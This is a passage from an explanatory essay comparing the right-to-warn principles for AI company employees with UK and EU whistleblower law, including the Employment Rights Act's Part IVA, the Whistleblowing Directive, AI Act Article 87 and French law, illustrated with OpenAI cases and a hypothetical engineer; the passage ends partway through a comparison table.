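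If Aschenbrenner is right, the channel to the board failed because the company punished him for using it, even though the directors may have read the memo and improved security. Anonymity would not have helped him much, because colleagues who had seen the memo would have recognised it. Under the fourth principle, he would have had a good case for telling the public that OpenAI had reprimanded him for writing to its directors, but a much weaker case for publishing the memo, which could have shown spies where to look. If OpenAI is right about why it dismissed him, the dismissal was not a failure of the channel. Even then, a formal warning for contacting the board would discourage others from doing so.

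The second case is even more open to dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues she worried about harm to users. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

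Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI linked his dismissal to the memo. No comparable public evidence links Beiermeister's dismissal to her objections. She disagreed with OpenAI, which later dismissed her for a stated reason that she disputes. This could be retaliation, or the company could have been enforcing its rules against someone who was also a critic. The internal process may not have failed if OpenAI listened to her objections and decided to go ahead anyway.

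A company that accepted the fourth principle would have to decide how much proof of retaliation to require. Requiring certainty would make the protection worthless, because employers rarely admit to retaliation, but accepting any dismissal that follows a complaint as proof would be too lenient. A workable standard between the two would be a reasonable belief supported by specific facts, such as a manager's remark or milder treatment of other employees for similar conduct.

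### How often official channels fail

Researchers know more about the people whom official channels failed than about how often those channels fail. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, in 2021 had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation, evidently without resolving it. This figure doesn't measure how often internal channels fail, because it leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem and who therefore had no reason to go to the SEC.

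AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This must be partly because most people report internally first, and partly because a company can hardly punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it does not know about the report. The figure does not show what share of people who reported internally suffered retaliation.

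There is also evidence that internal channels can work. A 2020 George Washington University study, which AIWI also cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer significant lawsuits. This is only a correlation, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that internal reporting is usually pointless.

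The evidence on AI companies comes mostly from AIWI's interviews and survey. AIWI found that many current and former insiders did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. Another said managers would automatically find out if someone took the whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns for better channels and may hear disproportionately from people who distrust the existing ones. If the pattern is real, some channels fail before anyone uses them, and counting ignored reports would miss those failures.

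Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, wrote that almost all of them had tried an official channel, usually after raising the problem informally more than once, before they approached the media or legislators. Journalists seldom meet the people whose companies listened, so this doesn't show how often official channels fail either. AI companies could help to show that by publishing how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many of the people who make them complain of retaliation. AIWI has asked them to do so, but according to its ratings, none does.

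## The United Kingdom's rules on disclosure to the public

British law has protected some disclosures to the press since 1999, regardless of what the employer has promised. The protection comes from Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. An employer may not dismiss a worker, or subject her to any other "detriment", for making a protected disclosure. The rules apply in England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has its own version.

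Part IVA sets different conditions depending on whom a worker tells. A worker who tells her employer has to meet the fewest, one who tells a regulator has to meet two more, and one who tells a newspaper has to meet the most. If her employer punishes her, she can complain to an employment tribunal, a specialist court for workplace disputes. The tribunal, rather than the worker or the company, decides whether she met the conditions. Like the right-to-warn signatories, Parliament did not define when other channels have failed, but it gave tribunals a list of things to consider.

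### What a worker can disclose

Every protected disclosure, whether to a manager or a newspaper, must first pass the test in section 43B. The worker has to disclose information. She must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest, and that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
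- sexual harassment
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

The problem can be past, present or likely to arise. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the kinds of problem covered, with effect from 6 April 2026.

In Britain, an employee who reasonably believes that a model endangers people's health or safety does not have to identify a law her company has broken. The signatories' complaint that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity is therefore wrong about Britain in such cases.

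The complaint still holds for some of the signatories' other worries, such as inequality and misinformation. These can do great harm without endangering anyone's health or safety, so a worker concerned about them would usually have to point to a breach of a legal obligation. Publishing a voluntary safety commitment does not in itself make it a legal obligation. A breach of foreign law may help her, because section 43B applies wherever the failure occurs and whichever country's law governs it. For example, an engineer in London could rely on evidence that her employer's American head office had broken a US state's AI law.

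The law is less clear about how probable the harm has to be. The worker must believe that someone's health or safety is at least "likely to be endangered", whereas many AI safety concerns are about a small chance of an enormous disaster. A small chance of mass deaths could still count as a present danger, just as a factory that stores explosives carelessly endangers its neighbours even if an explosion is improbable. But a tribunal might hesitate to apply this reasoning to a hazard that experts dispute, and there seems to be no decided case about frontier AI.

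Workers must disclose information to gain legal protection, so a specific warning is more likely to qualify than a general one. Saying "my company released the model with two of its six safety tests unfinished" discloses information, while "my company is reckless" is an opinion. Workers who want protection therefore have a reason to reveal facts, which will often be confidential.

Section 43B has two exclusions. First, a worker has no protection if she commits an offence by making the disclosure. This exclusion applies, for example, to a civil servant who leaks classified material in breach of the Official Secrets Act, and it could also apply to an AI company's staff if they work on classified government contracts. Breaking a confidentiality agreement is not normally a crime, so it does not normally trigger this exclusion. Second, a company's lawyers cannot rely on Part IVA to reveal what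 the company told them when it sought legal advice.

### Telling the employer or a regulator

Under section 43C, a worker who tells her employer about a problem only has to meet the conditions in section 43B. If the problem is mainly another organisation's responsibility, she can tell that organisation instead. For example, someone at an outside testing firm could report a dangerous model to the company that built it.

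A report to an outsider also counts as a report to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. When Anthropic's staff use the outside provider's reporting tool, the law treats them as telling Anthropic. The same rule might have helped Korbak if he had worked in London and OpenAI had set up a procedure for him to raise safety concerns with METR, because using it would have counted as telling OpenAI. Workers can also disclose information to a lawyer while getting legal advice, so an employee can check her legal position before going further.

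Section 43F covers reports to a prescribed person, a body that UK regulations name to receive disclosures on a given subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that body's remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true. She doesn't have to tell her employer first. This rule resembles the second right-to-warn principle, under which employees could approach a regulator and the board at the same time.

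### Who covers frontier AI

More than 60 organisations and individuals are prescribed persons, according to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, and most of them oversee a particular sector, often as its regulator. None appears to have frontier AI as its remit. In the November 2025 edition of the official list, *Whistleblowing*, the only bodies under the heading "Cyber" are two energy bodies.

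The closest match is probably the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. Its remit includes risks that "the activities of persons at work" create for the public. Training and releasing an AI model is an activity of people at work, so a worker could reasonably believe that a model's danger to the public falls within that remit. But HSE inspectors mostly deal with building sites and factories, and may not be able to assess a report that a model would help someone make a pathogen.

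Several other bodies cover parts of the subject. Ofcom, the communications regulator, deals with online services under the Online Safety Act 2023, the Information Commissioner with personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority with harm to consumers. A worker can also tell a member of the House of Commons about any matter that the regulations assign to a prescribed person. *Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, a 2014 edition of the list from BIS, the former business department, explained this rule. Under it, she could take a concern within the HSE's remit to an MP.

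Ministers changed the list of prescribed persons through an order on sanctions in May 2025, and again through the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026. The second order, made on 28 April 2026, added some bodies and altered the remits of others from 2 June. Because the list changes so often, an employee should check the current version before relying on it.

The government body with the most relevant expertise is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. But it describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no regulatory powers, and does not appear to be a prescribed person. ControlAI, a campaign group that calls the British AI sector unregulated, has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. That would give ministers an obvious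 reason to prescribe it, though they could do so by order without waiting for Parliament to give it new powers. Prescribing AISI would be a modest reform, and it would let AI workers report most of the concerns the signatories had in mind to a competent official body.

### Going to the press

Section 43G covers disclosures to everyone else, including journalists, campaigners, outside researchers and the readers of a blog. The worker must reasonably believe that her information and any allegation in it are substantially true. She must not act for personal gain, which would rule out selling her story, although a reward that legislation provides for does not count against her. She also has to satisfy one of three alternative conditions, or gateways:

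1. She reasonably believes that her employer will subject her to a detriment if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
2. No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would probably lead someone to conceal or destroy the evidence.
3. She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or to a prescribed person.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal has to consider in particular:

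- who received the information
- how serious the problem is
- whether it is continuing or likely to happen in future
- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else
- what the employer or prescribed person did about any earlier report, or could reasonably be expected to have done
- whether the worker followed the employer's authorised procedure, if she reported to the employer first

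The previous report is enough to satisfy the third gateway, however the employer responds. A worker who emailed her manager on Monday could satisfy it on Tuesday. But she would have to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to give the company only one day, which would be difficult unless the danger was urgent.

Under the fourth right-to-warn principle, the other process has either failed or not failed, but a UK tribunal can weigh a slow or evasive reply against the seriousness of the danger. The same three-week silence might justify a leak about a model that could help build weapons but not one about sloppy record-keeping. The tribunal can also handle cases in which the company investigates and disagrees. It considers what the employer could reasonably have been expected to do, so executives cannot settle the question by declaring that they held a fair debate. Because of this flexibility,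 however, the worker learns whether she was protected only after she has gone public.

The confidentiality factor covers only duties that the employer owes to other people, such as a customer whose data appears in a leaked file. It does not cover the worker's own duty to keep her employer's secrets, and Part IVA contains no exception for trade secrets. But the list of factors is not exhaustive, so a tribunal could still hold it against her if she published technical details that were not needed to understand the problem.

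Section 43G covers disclosures to any outside recipient, so unlike the fourth principle, it can protect a worker who goes to a discreet group of experts instead of a newspaper. A British tribunal would probably view disclosure to the experts more favourably. If AISI is not a prescribed person, a report to it has to meet the conditions in section 43G, but the choice of recipient would again count in the worker's favour.

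The other two gateways are harder to use. The first requires the worker to have reasonable grounds to believe that her employer will punish her. Her company's treatment of colleagues who raised similar concerns could provide those grounds, but a general fear of unpopularity is not enough. The second is available only if no prescribed person covers the risk. If the HSE's broad remit covers AI risks, a worker who expects her managers to delete the evidence cannot use this gateway, even though the HSE may be unable to assess what she sends it.

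Since 2013 a worker has not had to prove that she acted in good faith. Resenting her manager therefore does not disqualify her from protection, though a tribunal can reduce her compensation if she acted in bad faith.

### Exceptionally serious failures

Section 43H covers the emergencies that the signatories did not provide for. The problem must be "of an exceptionally serious nature", but a worker who relies on the section does not have to pass through any of the gateways. She can go straight to the public even if she has not told her employer and does not fear punishment. She must still reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances, especially in her choice of recipient.

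Parliament did not define that phrase, and tribunals decide what it means case by case, according to the official guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*. A model that gives criminals working instructions for starting a pandemic would surely qualify, but a missed deadline for a safety report would not.

Section 43H puts much of the risk on the worker. She needs only a reasonable belief that her facts are right, but the text requires the problem to be exceptionally serious and does not mention her belief about its seriousness. A worker who sincerely overestimates the danger could therefore lose her protection. This matters for AI because well-informed people disagree widely about how dangerous a given model is. A worker who has time to report internally first would be safer relying on section 43G.

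### Confidentiality agreements

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would prevent her from making a protected disclosure. This applies to settlements and exit agreements as well as employment contracts. If OpenAI had given its 2024 exit agreement to an employee in London, it could not have enforced the lifelong ban on criticism against a protected disclosure. The ban might still have applied to other criticism, such as harsh opinions that revealed no information.

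Section 43J may do less to protect equity. It applies to agreements with the worker's employer, but an engineer in London may work for a British subsidiary and receive her shares under a separate agreement with the American parent company. Her lawyers would have to argue that the two companies should count as one employer for this purpose, or that taking away her shares was a detriment for which the subsidiary was responsible, and neither argument is certain to succeed.

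A worker also cannot tell from the section in advance which disclosures are protected. Someone who reads a strict confidentiality clause and cannot afford a lawyer may obey it even where it is void. A company might argue that the worker owes it a duty of confidence independent of any agreement. She may then need the separate public-interest defence to breach of confidence.

### Two cases

The best-known recent case about going to the press involved Josie Stewart, a civil servant at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) who worked in its crisis centre during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Another official, Raphael Marshall, told a parliamentary committee that the department had handled the evacuation chaotically. Ministers disputed his account. To support Marshall, Stewart then gave an anonymous interview and leaked emails to the BBC programme *Newsnight*. According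 to BBC News' *Kabul evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case*, some of the emails suggested that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had been involved in evacuating a pet charity, which he had denied.

In January 2022 a BBC journalist accidentally exposed her by posting images of the emails that showed part of her address. The FCDO suspended her, withdrew her security clearance, and then dismissed her because it had no suitable job for someone without clearance.

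In February 2025 the tribunal decided largely in her favour. Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case* that the tribunal found she had reasonably believed her disclosure was in the public interest. The tribunal also considered it reasonable for her to go to the national public broadcaster when the allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them. James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government*, a statement by her solicitors, called this the first ruling that a civil servant could lawfully share unauthorised information directly with the media.

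The tribunal upheld Stewart's complaint about the loss of her clearance but rejected her complaint about the suspension, The Independent reported. It also rejected her claim that the dismissal was automatically unfair under section 103A, which applies when a protected disclosure is the main reason for dismissing someone. It found the dismissal unfair on ordinary grounds, because the FCDO had never considered her argument that she was a whistleblower.

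An AI company could do much the same by cutting off an engineer's access to its systems and then dismissing her because she cannot work without it. Stewart's case suggests that a tribunal would examine each step separately, and that an employee can show that losing her access was retaliation but fail to show that her dismissal was.

Other tribunals do not have to follow the decision, and its facts were unusually favourable. Protect, a whistleblowing charity that welcomed the result, pointed out that Stewart had only confirmed what was already public and had revealed nothing genuinely sensitive. Most AI employees who need the fourth principle would be revealing something new. The case was also slow. Stewart lost her job in 2022, and her lawyers worked unpaid for years. Her solicitors said that the FCDO tried to restrict public access to the proceedings and limit her legal team's access to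 evidence. The Employment Tribunal (2023) ordered her to remove several passages from her witness statement because they were covered by parliamentary privilege, an issue the judge had never known to arise in an employment case. An AI company would be more likely to ask for secrecy to protect its technology, but the delay and expense could be similar.

Protect's chief executive wanted a statutory commissioner with broad powers to investigate whistleblowing in the civil service. This commissioner would not help staff at private companies, but a similar office for AI could serve as the independent expert body that Saunders proposed.

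Edwin Jesudason, a consultant surgeon, had less success. Between 2009 and 2014 he accused his department at Alder Hey, a children's hospital, of serious failures. He took his allegations to the hospital trust, several regulators and the media, according to Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G in Jesudason* (2020). He brought whistleblowing claims after his employment ended, lost them, and lost again in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The law firm DAC Beachcroft concluded that an employer is not necessarily liable for publicly rebutting a whistleblower's allegations, even if the rebuttal damages the whistleblower's reputation. An AI company whose engineer goes to the press can therefore usually defend itself there too. That seems fair, since the public would otherwise hear only one side, but a large company can publicize its denial much more widely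 than the engineer can publicize her accusation.

### If the engineer worked in London

Suppose the engineer who reported her company's unfinished dangerous-capability test works in London. After 30 days without a reply, she gave a reporter the test summary, leaving out the technical methods.

She would struggle most with section 43B. The fourth principle would protect her because the model could cause harm, but in Britain her information must tend to show that someone's health or safety is at least likely to be endangered. An unfinished test shows only that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous. She would have a much better case if the finished part of the test had produced alarming results, such as the model giving useful help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. Without such results, she could argue that releasing a powerful model before testing it endangers people,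 as selling an untested drug would. A tribunal might accept this, but it would want evidence that models of this kind can do serious harm. She could instead try to show that a British or foreign law required the company to finish the test.

If she passes that test, the remaining conditions mostly favour her. Her internal report opened the third gateway. But because she made it anonymously, she would have to prove it was hers, so she should have kept a copy or a reference number. The model is still available, the company ignored its own deadline, and she followed the company's procedure. She also removed the material most valuable to competitors. The company's best argument would be that she could have gone to the HSE or AISI before the press. Part IVA does not require her to do so, but a tribunal could consider her decision not to when judging whether she acted reasonably.

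She could still qualify for protection if the company sent a reasoned reply on day 20, but the leak would be harder to justify, particularly if independent experts had agreed with the company. Even if another team had finished the test, she could keep her protection as long as she reasonably believed her account was substantially true. A tribunal would probably ask what she had done to check.

If she had gone straight to the reporter, she would have needed good reason to expect punishment, or a problem serious enough for section 43H. Strong evidence that the released model was already helping people make a biological weapon would probably be enough, but an unfinished test probably would not.

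## The European Union's rules on disclosure to the public

A worker in the European Union usually has to tell a public authority about a problem before she can safely tell the press, whereas in Britain a report to her employer can be enough. The EU rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), often called the Whistleblowing Directive. It sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law, though a state may protect whistleblowers more generously.

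The states had until December 2021 to do this, and all of them had passed a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for people who work in AI. They caution that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet confirmed that all these laws were adequate. In 2024 the Commission had found that several fell short in the subjects they covered or in their protection against retaliation. A worker therefore needs to check her own country's law as well as the Directive.

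### Which breaches the Directive covers

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, the environment, privacy, the security of information systems and financial services. An AI company could break EU law in several of these areas, for example by training a chatbot on medical records it had no right to use.

Under the Directive, a worker who discloses a danger has to connect it to an EU rule, whereas a British worker can disclose a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. So the right-to-warn signatories are mostly right about the Directive when they complain that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity.

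The European Union's definition of a breach includes conduct that is not strictly illegal but defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule. For example, if the law requires a company to test a model for a certain danger, and the company deliberately uses a method that cannot detect that danger, an employee could report this even if the company had complied with the letter of the law.

The worker can report reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment, and breaches that have not happened yet but are "very likely" to. The "very likely" test applies to the breach, so a worker can report an AI safety breach even when a disaster is unlikely. If a rule requires a company to control a one-in-a-thousand risk and the company ignores that risk, the company has already breached the rule.

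The Directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, which settles a question about contractors that the signatories left open. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's actions. But Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. They think this includes someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, and someone abroad who has an EU contract. Most people who build frontier models in California neither work in the EU nor have an EU contract.

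### Reasonable belief

When she reported her information, the worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true and fell within the Directive's scope. She keeps her protection even if an investigation later shows that she was wrong. To meet the scope requirement, she needs some idea of which rule the company is breaking, so she has good reason to get legal advice first. The Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available.

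The Directive penalizes whistleblowers only if they knowingly publish false information, and lets anyone harmed by it claim compensation. A whistleblower who makes an honest but careless mistake may lose her protection, but faces no special penalty for having spoken. Zvi, by contrast, wanted companies to deal harshly with people whose warnings turned out to be wrong.

### Internal and external reports

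Private companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, which they can pay an outside provider to run. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give it to an impartial person or department. It must give the worker feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days run out.

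Feedback means telling the worker what the company has done or plans to do, and why. A form letter saying the company takes safety seriously would not count. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, but the three-month limit applies when its workers in the EU raise a concern about a breach that the Directive covers.

Each member state must also name authorities to receive external reports. These too must acknowledge a report within seven days, and they must give feedback within three months, or six if the case justifies it. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it to one that can and tell the worker. A worker in the EU is therefore less likely than one in Britain to suffer for choosing the wrong regulator.

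Member states must encourage people to report internally first where the company can fix the problem and they do not fear retaliation. A worker may still go straight to an authority or use both channels at once. If she gives her company three months before contacting an authority, she could wait more than nine months for both answers, whereas if she contacts the authority on the first day, she should have its answer within six.

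The Directive lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously keeps her protection if her employer later discovers who she is.

### Going public under Article 15

Article 15 protects a person who makes information available to the public in any of these situations:

1. She has reported the breach to an authority, either directly or as well as reporting it internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback.
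2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that, if she reported to an authority, she would risk retaliation or the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. Her reason must lie in the particular circumstances of the case. For example, someone might destroy the evidence, or the authority might be colluding with the company.

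A worker who qualifies for the second or third route can publish on the day she discovers the problem, without first telling her company or an authority.

Anyone who uses the first route must already have reported to an authority. Koivula and Koch describe this condition too loosely, as if an unanswered internal report were enough, and a worker who followed their summary could lose her protection.

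Article 15 does not define "appropriate action". Unlike the other two routes, the first does not depend on what the worker reasonably believed, so a court could find that an authority acted appropriately even if she had good reason to think otherwise. The Directive counts closing a case as a form of follow-up, so an authority that examines the evidence and finds no breach has probably done enough. The signatories left open what should happen when a company investigates and disagrees with an employee. The Directive is fairly clear that she can take the dispute to an independent authority, but cannot go to the press merely because the authority disagrees with her too.

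Article 15's emergency route is easier to satisfy than its British counterpart, because the worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. In Britain the problem must actually be exceptionally serious. Article 15's reference to irreversible damage also suits AI, since a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it, cannot recall them. If a company is about to publish them, three months is far too long for a worker to wait for an answer.

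The third route does not let a worker publish merely because she expects her manager to punish her for an internal report, since she can avoid that channel by going to an authority. A low opinion of regulators in general would probably not be enough either. She would have a better argument if she knew that the authority had nobody who could assess an advanced model, because it would then have little prospect of dealing with her particular report.

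None of these routes covers a worker who gives information in confidence to an outside safety organisation. That is not a disclosure to the public, and it is an internal report only if the organisation runs the company's channel. The fourth principle has the same gap, but British law does not. Koivula and Koch mention an AIWI service called Third Opinion, which avoids this risk by letting AI workers put anonymous questions to a panel of experts without revealing confidential information.

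### Protection from lawsuits and punishment

A worker who follows these rules does not break any restriction on disclosure and cannot be held liable for what she reveals, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection applies to claims for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets, so a company could not defeat it by claiming copyright in an internal report.

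The necessity condition gives legal force to the signatories' request that employees avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If a worker publishes a safety report together with unrelated source code, her company can still sue her over the code. She is not liable for how she obtained the documents, unless she committed a separate crime to get them, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

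The European Union's list of forbidden retaliation is much longer than OpenAI's. Besides dismissal and demotion, it includes bad references, loss of income, blacklisting across an industry, and harm to a person's reputation, particularly on social media. The rules forbid only unjustified harm, so a company could presumably still correct a false accusation in public, as Jesudason's former employer did in Britain, but a campaign to discredit the whistleblower personally would be harder to defend.

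The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she made a report or disclosure and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". If Aschenbrenner had worked in the EU and his memo had concerned a breach that the Directive covers, OpenAI would have had to prove that it dismissed him for a legitimate reason. A company can still dismiss a whistleblower who has harassed a colleague, but it must produce evidence.

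Workers cannot sign away their rights under the Directive in a contract, an exit agreement or an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. OpenAI therefore cannot enforce its ban on media leaks against disclosures the Directive protects.

### Classified information and national security

The Directive does not override national or EU rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or criminal procedure. Member states remain responsible for national security, and the Directive generally does not apply to reports of breaches of the procurement rules for defence or security contracts.

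These exclusions leave most AI company secrets within the Directive, because a company cannot make a test result classified by marking it "confidential". The exclusions matter more to an engineer who adapts a model for an army or an intelligence service. If she learns of a danger from classified files, the Directive gives her no right to publish them, however serious the danger.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

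Until August 2026, an AI worker had to fit her concern under one of the subjects the Directive already covered. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, removed that requirement for breaches of its own rules. Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them.

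On 2 August 2026, the Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reported the Commission's warning that this protection would not be automatic before then. Koivula and Koch expected some member states to be late in adding the Act to their national whistleblower laws, so protection may still be less certain in some countries.

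The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, only days before Article 87 took effect. It left Article 87's wording and starting date unchanged but postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. A company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply, so the delay reduces what workers can report. Until the new duties begin, someone who works on a biased hiring tool, for instance, may have to rely on another EU rule, such as data protection law.

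The postponement did not affect general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks. Their developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duties bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. An employee in Paris can therefore report a breach by her employer's American parent company.

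### The AI Office's reporting tool

Workers can send such reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. In late November 2025 it opened an online channel, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or certain other AI systems can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets them answer the Office's questions and follow the case without giving their names.

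The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case. According to Pingen, it aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The tool provides much of what the signatories wanted from a regulator, including anonymity and a recipient with relevant expertise. It does not fully meet their test for an adequate process, because its reports do not go to the company's board or an independent organisation.

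The AI Office also has powers that Britain's AISI lacks. For AI systems that the Office supervises directly, the 2026 amendments allow it to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy the company's records, question its staff and order the company to provide access to those systems.

The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as people who report to national authorities, but in 2025 Koivula and Koch expected a report to a national authority to give the strongest protection. Article 15 gives some reason for caution, because its first route refers to the chapters on company channels and national authorities. A worker who reported only to the AI Office might have to argue in court that its failure to act entitled her to publish. National law can remove this doubt, as French law does.

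### A serious risk that breaches no rule

The signatories worried most about dangers that no law yet addressed. The AI Act makes this a smaller problem than it was in 2024, because some of its duties are very broad. The Act classes the most advanced general-purpose models, which could cause large-scale harm, as having systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk, and CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that they also have duties on incident reporting and cybersecurity.

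An employee who thinks such a model could help someone make a pathogen needs reasonable grounds to believe that her company did not assess the risk properly or did too little about it. She does not need to find a rule about pathogens. Most of the catastrophic dangers the signatories had in mind could be described as failures of this kind, at least once a company has put the model on the market.

It is less clear how much a company must do to comply. The best guide is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The Code is voluntary and describes one way to comply with the AI Act. According to METR, the companies that signed its safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these companies are supposed to release a model only when all systemic risks are acceptable.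 An employee who can show that her company fell short of the Code has good evidence that it breached the Act, but not proof, because the company may have complied in another way.

The Code could also make more people aware of their rights. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and publishing the policy on the company's website (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Since publication is only an example, xAI and Google DeepMind did not necessarily break their commitments by not publishing their policies.

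A risk that a company has assessed and openly accepted is much harder to report. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly, adds sensible protections and releases it with a small remaining chance of catastrophe. If the AI Office considers that chance acceptable, the company has probably not breached the Act. An employee who believes the public would never accept the risk could argue that the release defeats the purpose of the law, but the company would have a strong reply. The fourth principle also handles this case poorly, though its wording at least covers the employee's concern.

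Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether workers could report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This could be a serious gap, since a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and an accident or theft could happen during that time.

### If the engineer worked in Paris

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples works in Paris. After 30 days without a reply from her company, she gave a reporter the summary of the unfinished test.

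French law would cover an AI engineer's concerns about risk more readily than British law. *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022*, published in the Journal officiel (2022), revised France's whistleblower rules and went further than the Directive requires. A whistleblower in France can disclose a threat to the general interest even if nobody has broken a rule, provided she acts in good faith and receives no direct payment for her information. An engineer with good evidence that her company released a powerful model without fully testing it could probably show such a threat, and she might also be able to show a breach of the AI Act.

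She told only her company before going to the press. The fourth principle would protect her, and a British tribunal might, but in France an unanswered internal report does not entitle her to go to the press. There, she would have to show that she did not need to approach an authority first.

She could argue that there was an imminent or manifest danger to the general interest, which would be convincing if the finished part of the test had shown the model giving useful help with a pathogen, and less so if the company did not know what the model could do. The French provision mentions the danger but not the whistleblower's reasonable belief in it, though French courts should interpret the provision in line with the Directive where they can. She would struggle to argue that an authority could not have helped her, because the AI Office accepts anonymous reports and specialises in such models.

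French law contains another obstacle, which could affect the people with the most alarming evidence. A whistleblower cannot use the emergency route, or the route for retaliation and ineffective authorities, if publication would harm the interests of national defence and security. The government or the company might claim that an article would cause such harm if it told readers that a particular model can help them make a biological weapon. The limit does not apply to someone who has already reported to an authority and received no adequate response, although she still may not publish defence secrets.

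She would have been safer reporting to the AI Office on the same day she reported to her company. French law expressly allows a whistleblower to go public if an EU body has not answered her report within a period set by government decree. But under the law as published in the Journal officiel, a whistleblower who reports anonymously to an authority cannot go public on this basis. To keep that option, she would have to give the AI Office her name and trust it to keep her identity confidential.

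A reasoned reply from her company on day 20 would not have changed her position much, because her right to publish depends mainly on how the authority responds. If the AI Office looked into the matter and agreed with the company, she would probably lose her best legal basis for going to the press. If another team had finished the test, she could still be protected, provided she had reasonable grounds for believing otherwise. She was sensible to remove the technical methods, because she is free from civil liability only if she reasonably believed that everything she disclosed was necessary to protect the interests at stake.

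If she did qualify, French law would protect her well. Her dismissal would be void, and a judge could order the company to advance her legal costs, as well as her living expenses if the disclosure had badly damaged her finances. French law also forbids employers from penalising protected whistleblowers when distributing shares. OpenAI's departing staff were threatened with a similar penalty in 2024. Her lawyers might still have to show that the rule on shares binds an American parent company.

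### The three sets of rules compared

The EU column below gives the Directive's minimum, which national law may improve on.

| | Fourth principle | UK law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Any argument that an AI system is causing harm or could cause it | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage and a few other listed problems | Breaches of EU law in listed areas and, since 2 August 2026, of the AI Act |
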